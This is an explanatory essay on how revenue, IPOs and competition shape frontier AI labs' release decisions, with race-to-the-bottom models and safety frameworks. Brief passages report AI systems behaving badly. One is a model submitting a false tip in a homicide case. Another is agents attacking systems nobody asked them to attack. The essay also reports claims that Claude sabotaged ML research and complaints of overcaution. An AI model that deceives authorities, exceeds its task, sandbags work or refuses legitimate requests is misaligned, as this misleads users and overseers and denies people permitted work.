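# How commercial fragility and competition shape what frontier AI labs release

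## What a frontier lab is and what it can lose

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Five of the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All of them repeatedly face release decisions, which are choices about whether to release a new model, when, to whom and with what limits. A careless release can lead to a public scandal, a lawsuit or a government order, but a lab may lose customers to a competitor if it moves too slowly.

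At the start of September 2026, OpenAI said that its new model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would at first get the strongest of those abilities. The same week, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. It released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models with looser safeguards (measures that block or limit harmful use or harmful behaviour of a model), because customers had complained that the earlier versions refused legitimate requests. Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* that both companies were trying to impress investors and reassure governments at once. The percentages measure how often the safeguards intervene, but not how many of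 the dropped interventions had been stopping somebody dangerous.

Both companies were then preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) had announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and OpenAI, valued at $852 billion according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, had followed. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that on September 11 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026 and said that "given everything happening with safety" the moment was ill-advised. It also cites a press report from June that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027, amid choppy markets. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its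 CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Safety concerns may have strengthened the decision to delay, but they can hardly have been the only reason for it. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

### Stand-alone labs and labs inside larger firms

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no other business to fall back on. The other three labs are part of companies that do. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is a division of Google, whose parent Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising. Meta, which trains its models in-house, also earns most of its money from advertising, on Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and his rocket company SpaceX owns it.

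A parent company with other income can fund a lab through a bad year or a long delay. In June, Axios judged in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that Anthropic was leading the field but that its lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. But a parent also has more to lose. A scandal over Gemini could hurt Google's standing with advertisers and regulators who have no particular interest in AI, whereas a scandal at a stand-alone lab would hurt only the lab. A parent can also merge or close a lab for its own reasons, even without a crisis.

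The companies also do business with each other. Alphabet and SpaceX both sell computing capacity to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported this from Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company selling shares must disclose its finances and risks (Form S-1 in the United States). Two of Anthropic's competitors therefore profit when it grows, and they supply computing capacity it needs to operate.

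Labs also differ in who makes the final decision. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. OpenAI divides its governance between a non-profit and a for-profit body, and Altman told *Fortune* that the arrangement exists for decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". These structures make it easier for a lab to put safety ahead of income, but they don't determine how often it will.

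### How labs earn, and how easily customers leave

Labs sell their models in three main ways. Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot. Software developers and companies pay per token, a fragment of text a few characters long that the model reads or writes. Large organisations sign contracts, which may set a minimum spend in return for a lower price. A lab inside a bigger firm also brings an indirect return, since a better model can improve the parent's search engine, social network or cloud service.

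The mix matters because the three sorts of income are not equally safe. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and by Kahn's account about 80% of it came from business customers paying by use. Many of them may cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". By April, more than 1,000 customers were spending at a rate of over $1 million a year, but even customers that large can quickly cut their spending if they pay by the token.

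Anthropic has tried to move such customers onto multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel. At the end of June, its contracted business still to be delivered totaled about $10.8 billion, less than two-thirds of its $17 billion in sales the following quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But it had $895.4 billion of compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

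Switching is often technically simple, because a program sends text to a model and gets text back, and an engineer can point it at another company's model with small changes. Customers stay because they would have to redo the work around the model, such as instructions that staff have tuned for that model, connections to internal data, and a security review. Labs would like switching to be harder. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes wrote that one of Anthropic's hurdles is to become so deeply embedded in its clients' work that switching is almost impossible, so Rolfes evidently thought that customers could still leave in 2026.

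There is some evidence that they do. In April Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). In the same article Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter, though it was still about 45% in three months. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors', complaints about how long it kept customers' data, and the strength of Astra, while noting that some people blamed seasonal effects. One quarter of data isn't enough to separate these causes. The complaints about data retention matter, though,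 because Anthropic had initially required the storage of customer data so that it could watch for misuse, and this safety measure may have lost it sales.

### The steps of a release decision

Before a lab releases a model, its staff, and often outside testers, try to find out what harm it could do, such as helping somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it acts against its instructions. They compare the results with the lab's safety framework, its published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the top level on the company's own cybersecurity scale, as ITmedia NEWS reported in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). OpenAI had paused the model about a month before its release because it triggered safety protocols, according to Fadilpašić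 (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Such a threshold can set conditions for release rather than forbid it.

Those conditions are mostly safeguards, which can block legitimate users, such as a hospital's researcher or a company's own security team, and can also let attackers through. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might misclassify legitimate work as misuse and slow, pause or halt it. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that its safeguards were "incomplete" and that people had already got round them, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Tightening a given filter to catch more attackers also interrupts more legitimate customers. Reducing both errors requires a better filter, which takes time to build.

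Next the lab decides who gets the model. In a staged release, it gives the model to selected users first and widens access later. OpenAI limited the available version of Astra to defensive security work, and ITmedia NEWS described a programme called Daybreak that would give defenders the more advanced functions in stages. A staged release lets the lab learn from a small group before a mistake can spread and gives defenders a head start on attackers, but customers who are still waiting may buy elsewhere.

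The lab can also hold back a model or withdraw it. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI pulled the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1, in late September because of security worries. Stopping is least disruptive before launch. After launch, a lab that runs the model on its own or rented computers can still restrict it or switch it off, but this breaks whatever customers have built on it. A lab that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), as Meta did with its Llama models, cannot do this because anyone may have a copy.

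A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Let *L* be the lab's exposure, meaning how much it would lose if a given setback happened. (A setback is any event that harms a lab's reputation, legal standing, finances or permission to operate.) Suppose extra testing lowers the chance of that setback from *p* to *q*, and the delay costs *D* in lost business. On commercial grounds alone, waiting pays when

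(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *D*.

In an invented example, a month of testing cuts the chance of a $20 billion setback from 3% to 1%, which makes the testing worth $400 million. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If the delay sent a tenth of one month's sales to a competitor, the lab would lose $570 million in revenue, more than the testing is worth, though the lost profit might be less than $400 million. If the setback were twice as large, the testing would be worth $800 million, more than the lost revenue. Nobody knows these quantities well, so temperament and wishful thinking can have a large influence on the decision. *L* also includes only the lab's own losses, so harm to other people counts only to the extent that it causes losses for the lab.

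### What there is to lose

A lab's exposure can be financial, reputational, or legal and regulatory. Financial exposure covers lost sales, costs that continue after those sales are lost, and funding that investors withhold. Reputational exposure is the possible loss of trust among customers, employees and the public. Legal and regulatory exposure ranges from damages and fines to orders restricting what a lab may sell.

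In practice, one kind of loss leads to another. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court case ended, and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases. About 90 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Companies have a legal motive to list many risks, since investors can sue over one that was left out, so the list is good evidence of what Anthropic's lawyers thought possible but not of what its managers thought likely.

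An unforced error is a setback that a lab could have avoided by taking more care. A lab makes one if it skips a test, or launches with a filter it knows is broken, and then has to apologise. The Pentagon dispute was a different kind of setback, because Anthropic foresaw a quarrel and chose to keep its policy anyway. Many cases fall in between. Philadelphia police officials said in 2026 that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. Whether to call that an unforced error depends on whether reasonable testing would have caught the behaviour.

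Most setbacks are survivable. A few might end a developer's position, a phrase that can mean at least four different things:

- Bankruptcy, when a lab cannot pay its debts. Even this may not finish the lab, since a court can let it reorganise, and its models and staff may carry on under new owners.
- A forced sale, when a lab runs so short of money or computing capacity that it has to accept a buyer. The research continues and the independence goes.
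- Loss of market access, when a government bars a lab from selling to certain customers or in a whole country. The ban may be narrow, as with federal agencies and Anthropic, or temporary.
- Dropping out of the leading group. The company survives and may even make money, but its models are no longer near the frontier.

Labs inside larger firms are largely shielded from bankruptcy and forced sale, but they are as exposed as any other lab to falling behind. That is also the hardest of these dangers to assign a date to, because a bankruptcy has a court filing, while a lab falls behind over several releases and can explain away each one. Anthropic evidently takes the danger seriously. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core plan is to have its AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails.

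Observers disagree about how these dangers affect release decisions. One view is that labs are careful because they have so much to lose, and a grave setback would hurt them more than a delay. Another is that competition overrides caution, because the harm from falling behind comes sooner and looks more certain than the harm from a failure. A third view is that labs are careful about the wrong harms, those that hurt the company rather than everyone else. Chakravorti (2026) made a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the prospectus contained little about the risks the rest of the public would bear.

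## The view that having much to lose makes labs careful

A company that expects large profits for many years has a reason to be careful, even if its managers have no scruples. If it could lose those profits by rushing a launch, only a very large reward would justify the risk. Frontier labs seem to be in this position. Anthropic went public at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That was more than 20 times a year's sales at the third-quarter rate. Most of the valuation therefore depended on future profits, and a month's head start on a competitor seems worth little compared with them.

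### How a reputation can enforce a promise

The economics behind this view goes back at least to Klein and Leffler (1981), who asked in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* when a firm would keep a promise about quality that no court would enforce. In their model, managers care only about wealth, and buyers cannot tell before a purchase whether a product is better than some minimum quality. A firm can therefore profit by selling a cheap version at the price of a good one, but only once, because buyers tell each other and never trust the firm again.

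Surprisingly, this threat is not enough by itself. In a perfectly competitive market the price falls to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns no surplus and loses nothing when its customers leave. Cheating then always pays, and buyers who foresee this will pay only for the minimum quality. Honesty needs a price comfortably above cost. Let *H* be the surplus that an honest firm earns each year, *C* the surplus from a single year of cheating, and *r* the interest rate. A permanent income of *H* is worth *H*/*r* today, and *C*, which arrives at the end of the year, is worth *C*/(1 + *r*). The firm keeps its promise when *H*/*r* is the larger of the two, which is the same as

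*C*/*H* < (1 + *r*)/*r*.

At an interest rate of 5%, a year of cheating would have to bring in more than 21 times a normal year's surplus to be worthwhile. This is why a good name can strongly restrain an established firm. But the result depends on a secure future. Managers who think a competitor may soon overtake them should discount later profits much more heavily, and at a rate of 50% a year the figure drops from 21 to 3.

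A firm also has more to lose when it couldn't recover its investments after its customers left. A brand is worth little after a scandal, so Klein and Leffler treated heavy spending on advertising as a sign that a firm means to keep its promises. A lab's name would lose its value in the same way, but its computing contracts might keep some of theirs because another company could take over the chips. A price war between labs would weaken the incentive to be careful, since it would shrink the future profits that a lab could lose in a scandal.

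### When haste pays

The same reasoning gives a rule for release decisions. Let *G* be the profit that a lab gains by releasing early, *p* the added chance of a visible failure that comes with haste, and *V* the future profit that such a failure would destroy. Haste pays only if

*G* > *p* × *V*.

This is the earlier inequality about waiting, reversed. Here *p* is the total change that extra testing would make to the chance of a failure, and *V* is the part of the lab's exposure that consists of future profits.

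Suppose that a failure would destroy $200 billion of future profit, about 13% of Anthropic's value when it listed, and that rushing adds one percentage point to the chance of it. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of $2 billion. If a lab of Anthropic's size could make an extra $3 billion in profit from a month's lead, counting new customers who stay on afterwards, then under this rule it should release early. It should wait only if rushing adds more than 1.5 percentage points to the chance of failure ($3 billion divided by $200 billion).

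The table gives *p* × *V* for other values, again with a gain of $3 billion from haste.

| Future profit at stake (*V*) | Haste adds 0.5 points | Haste adds 1 point | Haste adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion: release | $0.5 billion: release | $1.5 billion: release |
| $200 billion | $1 billion: release | $2 billion: release | $6 billion: wait |
| $1,000 billion | $5 billion: wait | $10 billion: wait | $30 billion: wait |

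In the middle row, the answer depends on whether *p* is nearer 1% or 3%. A lab learns this by testing, so a lab that cuts its tests short knows less about the risk in the case where that knowledge matters most.

Even a lab that followed the rule perfectly might not be very safe. Suppose it releases a model every two months and each time accepts an extra 1% chance of a grave failure because the gain outweighs that risk. After five years and 30 releases, its chance of at least one such failure is about 26% if the risks are independent.

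The rule also implies that some labs should be more careful than others. A failure of Gemini could damage Google's advertising business, so the *V* in Google's calculation may exceed everything Gemini itself will ever earn. A newcomer with few customers has little to lose, and a month's lead may decide whether it survives. The distance between labs matters too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites earlier economic work which found that, in a race with no finish line, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when the second-placed firm is far behind. The leading labs of 2026 were close enough for customers to move between them within a quarter.

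### Safety as a selling point

Besides protecting a lab against losses, caution could also win it business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expresses this hope in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a lab can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that labs start to compete on safety. If customers and recruits prefer the careful lab, its competitors have to match its standards to attract them.

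In October Amodei added, in a long reply to a critic, that the strategy is far more effective when the lab setting the example is itself at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. His claim is plausible, because few companies copy a competitor that is losing. But it means that Anthropic has to keep up with the labs it hopes to make less hasty, and Anthropic could use the argument to excuse almost any increase in speed.

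Amodei relies on regulation and agreements as well as example. In the September essay he warned that commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom, and he called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The only step Anthropic took by itself was to promise outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier labs and left limits on the rate of progress to agreements between companies and between countries. Mowshowitz found the same position in Anthropic's prospectus, that the company will accept the evaluators but will not slow down alone.

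Business customers probably pay for some kind of trust, since a bank that builds a model into its daily work must trust it not to leak records or destroy files. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, and PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated in June that the lab's existing customers were increasing their spending by about 40% a year.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers some support for this view. On its cover, the company tells investors that its legal purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Nolan reported that the company also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. Anthropic evidently thinks that its reputation affects its sales. But those customers would be worried about a political dispute, not an unsafe model, so the warning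 doesn't show that anyone pays more for a safer model.

Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic presents its concern for safety as a commercial risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its position could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If it had expected investors to pay extra for that willingness, it would have had good reason to advertise it.

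Caution can also drive customers away. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a developer who says he once worked for Anthropic on contract, complained that Claude sabotaged machine-learning research. He had built a tool that passed such work to Astra or another model. An Anthropic spokesman replied that the company did not degrade answers about AI research while customers were using the model, but said that it had limited some research skills when it trained Fable 5.2. Complaints from a few users don't show how many sales were lost. Still, the dispute points to a difficulty for the race to the top. Every customer wants a model that won't delete its files, but may see a limit that protects other people as a defect.

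### When markets, courts and regulators reward care

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI in 2019, described when responsible development is profitable. By responsible development they meant testing a system's safety and security, studying its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. Markets reward this if the company and its customers both know how dangerous the product is, if customers prefer safer products and act on that preference, and if the company plans far enough ahead to care about losing them. Where markets don't reward it, liability law can make the company pay the people it harms, and regulation can inform buyers or impose penalties.

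Askell and colleagues suspected that all these incentives were weaker for AI than for most products. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot inspect the software that flies an aircraft, and the developer may misjudge it too. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Pedestrians cannot punish a carmaker by refusing to buy its cars, so without lawsuits or regulation the carmaker has too little reason to protect them.

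The paper also considers how much being first is worth. An early lead can help a firm secure scarce hardware and talent and attract customers who then find it hard to leave. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the paper cites evidence that they often do better. It therefore presents its argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, not as a forecast. If a lead is worth little, *G* is small and rushing is seldom worthwhile, which supports the view that labs will be careful. When customers can easily switch between models, a lab that releases first may lose its new customers as soon as a competitor catches up, but a lab that waits can lose its existing ones just as fast.

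If being first does pay, labs face what economists call a collective action problem: each might prefer that all of them were careful, yet rush because it expects the others to. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier:

- the labs trust one another;
- they all gain a lot if they all cooperate;
- a lab that holds back alone does not lose much;
- a lab that breaks ranks does not gain much;
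- they all lose a lot if nobody holds back.

Frontier labs share a reputation, so a serious accident at one would probably frighten customers and legislators away from the others too. The lab at fault would then bear only part of the loss. Klein and Leffler noticed the same problem in markets where buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product. Amodei urged every frontier lab to behave as if it had suffered the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. That is good advice, but a competitor that hopes to win OpenAI's customers has a reason to treat the incident as OpenAI's problem.

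All of this assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues did not believe that, but used it as a kind of worst case because other motives mostly make companies more careful. They also warned that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

### Reputation or branding

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers learn a product's quality as soon as they use it. An AI lab, however, can skip a safety test and suffer no visible harm for years. Klein and Leffler noted that cheating is more profitable when word of it spreads slowly, when new customers don't know about it, or when old customers forget it. Until harm appears, customers have to judge a lab by its published policies and public statements, which it can improve without making its models safer.

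Employees know much more about a lab than its customers do. In September a researcher leaving Anthropic wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". Labs have sometimes tried to keep such people quiet. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of putting concealed non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements, and of backing down only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. Buyers can't rely much on a lab's reputation if it depends partly on former staff staying silent.

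The sharpest attack on Anthropic's reputation came on November 18, 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the organisers' three main charges: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI doing the work of building better AI) while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its safety framework in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

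The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and several Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Nate Soares, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed.

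People with such different views probably had different reasons. Writing as So8res (2026), Soares argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that a company which builds a technology it thinks might destroy humanity, on the grounds that others would do it less safely, must do everything in its power to change that situation, and that Anthropic does not. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had criticised the company from nearly the opposite side, saying that it used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harms that chatbots already cause.

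The signatories are too varied for the complaint to be easily dismissed as the work of one faction. However, most of them have no inside knowledge of how any lab tests its models, and a few have their own AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The statement's introduction describes Anthropic and its competitors as all racing, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as different. The signatories did not claim that Anthropic was more dangerous than the others. The episode is therefore good evidence that well-informed people disagree about whether Anthropic deserves its reputation, though it is weak evidence about how safe the company is.

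Anthropic had answered similar charges earlier in the autumn. After the researcher's resignation, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October, Amodei gave a more specific reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies and had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its principles. One was sharing a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of these better, but listed other choices that he said had cost it money, including its support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, its strict biological safeguards, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices were expensive, but thought that other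 considerations had compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

Expensive choices are better evidence of a lab's intentions than slogans, because a lab that planned to break its promises would have less reason to make them. But customers can't use those choices to check whether the lab ran its tests properly on the latest model. The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised could check this. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would verify that a lab keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. How much they would strengthen the incentive to be careful depends on whether customers can read their findings.

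## The view that competition overrides caution

A lab can fear a scandal and still release a model too early. The calculations so far used a fixed cost for a delay, but the actual cost depends on what competitors do. No lab loses customers to the others if they all spend another month on testing, but a lab that does so alone may lose sales and have less money for its next model.

Waiting may not keep a dangerous capability out of public hands, since a competitor can release a similar model a few weeks later. Managers who care only about profit therefore have a reason to hurry, as do managers who care about the public and think that whoever overtakes them will be more reckless. On this view, competition keeps a lab from taking precautions that its competitors don't take, however much it fears a setback.

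### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this argument into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c*, which represents its skill and resources, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

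The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with a payoff of 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by cutting safety.

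Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its AI would avoid disaster only nine times in ten, but its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. A team that went on to 0.4 would win more often, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. At the equilibrium, the risk of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both chose complete safety.

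For *n* teams that don't know anyone's capability, the equilibrium is

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The formula balances two small effects. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a competitor that is equally careful. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for no benefit. Extra teams raise the danger because they shrink this second effect. One of five equal teams would have won anyway only one time in five, so its precautions seldom do it any good, and with *μ* and *e* still at 1 it settles for a safety level of 0.2.

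Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the risk of disaster under the paper's formulas with *μ* = 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

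A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win without taking risks, so it has little to lose by taking them. When all capabilities are public, the smaller the leader's lead, the less careful it can be if it wants to be sure of winning. Suppose the two capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a level just under 0.3, and it would prefer the resulting chance of success of nearly 30% to none. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.2, at which point the follower could not win even with no precautions.

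Adding more teams does not always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make it more likely that a strong team wins, and strong teams take few risks.

The model describes a single contest for one decisive prize, whereas real labs release AI systems repeatedly, share the market and react to each other. Its percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of an actual disaster, but the model does show that teams can create a risk they would all prefer to avoid.

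### When a penalty restores caution

In the original model, the team that causes a disaster suffers no more than the others do. That makes sense for a catastrophe that spares nobody, but not for a scandal or a lawsuit that falls on one company. Suppose, then, that a winner whose AI fails also loses *F*, measured against a prize of 1. Its expected payoff on winning is now *s* − (1 − *s*) × *F*. Balancing the same two effects as before, for teams that don't know any capability, gives

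*s* = [*F* + *μ*(1 + *F*)/*n*] / (*F* + *e*).

With *F* = 0, this is the original formula. The next table gives the safety level each team chooses when *μ* = 1. In the last row, *e* is 2, beyond the range Armstrong and colleagues studied. That row describes a company that cannot leave the race and loses as much when a competitor succeeds as it would have gained by winning.

| | No penalty | *F* = 0.5 | *F* = 1 | *F* = 4 |
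|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 20% | 53% | 70% | 100% |
| Two teams, *e* = 2 | 25% | 50% | 67% | 100% |

With two teams and ordinary enmity, a penalty as large as the prize is enough to restore complete safety. With five teams, the penalty must be four times the prize. If defeat would ruin the loser, it must be three times the prize even with two teams. So exposure makes labs more careful, but only if the penalty is large compared with both the gain from winning and the damage from losing. The view that competition overrides caution amounts to the belief that the penalty actual labs face is too small.

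Secrecy weakens the penalty further. If people trace only one failure in four back to the lab responsible, a penalty of 1 works like a penalty of 0.25, and two teams with ordinary enmity choose a safety level of 70% instead of 100%.

The penalty can benefit the teams themselves. In the first row, each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 without a penalty to 0.5 with a penalty of 1, because both teams then choose complete safety and neither incurs the penalty. A lab could therefore rationally support strict liability, provided it also applied to every competitor.

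### Later models of the race

Other researchers have built penalties for ignoring safety into their models from the start. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that ignore safety develop faster and avoid its cost, but they risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), unsafe teams risk customers finding out and refusing to adopt their products.

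*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how large such a penalty may have to be. Two companies that always develop safely earn 59 points each on average. When a company that is always unsafe competes with a safe one, the unsafe company earns 121.6 points if it doesn't fail, and the safe one earns 5.4. Two unsafe companies earn 68 each if they don't fail, and a company that fails loses everything.

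When the risk of failure exceeds about 13%, two safe companies do better on average than two unsafe ones. But up to a risk of 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Between 51.5% and 92.1% there are two equilibria, both safe or both unsafe, and a company does better by being safe if it expects the other to be. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. These figures assume that each company picks one policy and never changes it. That assumption is harsh, because a real lab can respond when a competitor acts unsafely.

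*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. In its model, two firms can change how fast they develop their capabilities at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of full speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with the other's.

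Let *k* be the yearly rate at which both firms' profits would grow if they raced side by side, and let *λ* be the yearly risk of disaster that racing brings, averaged in a suitable way. Two firms that start level with safety research earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing when

*λ* > (1 − *g*) × *k*.

If racing would raise profits by 30% a year and safety research moves at half racing speed, pacing is better for both firms once the risk exceeds 15% a year. But each firm must also expect the other to pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at high risk only pacing is, and in between the firms could settle into either. Faster safety research favours pacing, though the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. The firms in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so firms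 with any concern for the public would find pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model from the one it had in Armstrong and colleagues' older model. If a firm can hide a new capability until it deploys it, it can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. The two results are compatible because teams in the older model choose only once. They can use information about their competitors only to decide how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond when a competitor speeds up. Since labs compete again with every new AI model, the later result probably applies better to them, and it supports Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside every lab.

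### Safety rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI's own safety rules reflect this reasoning. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated in April of that year, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires of itself.

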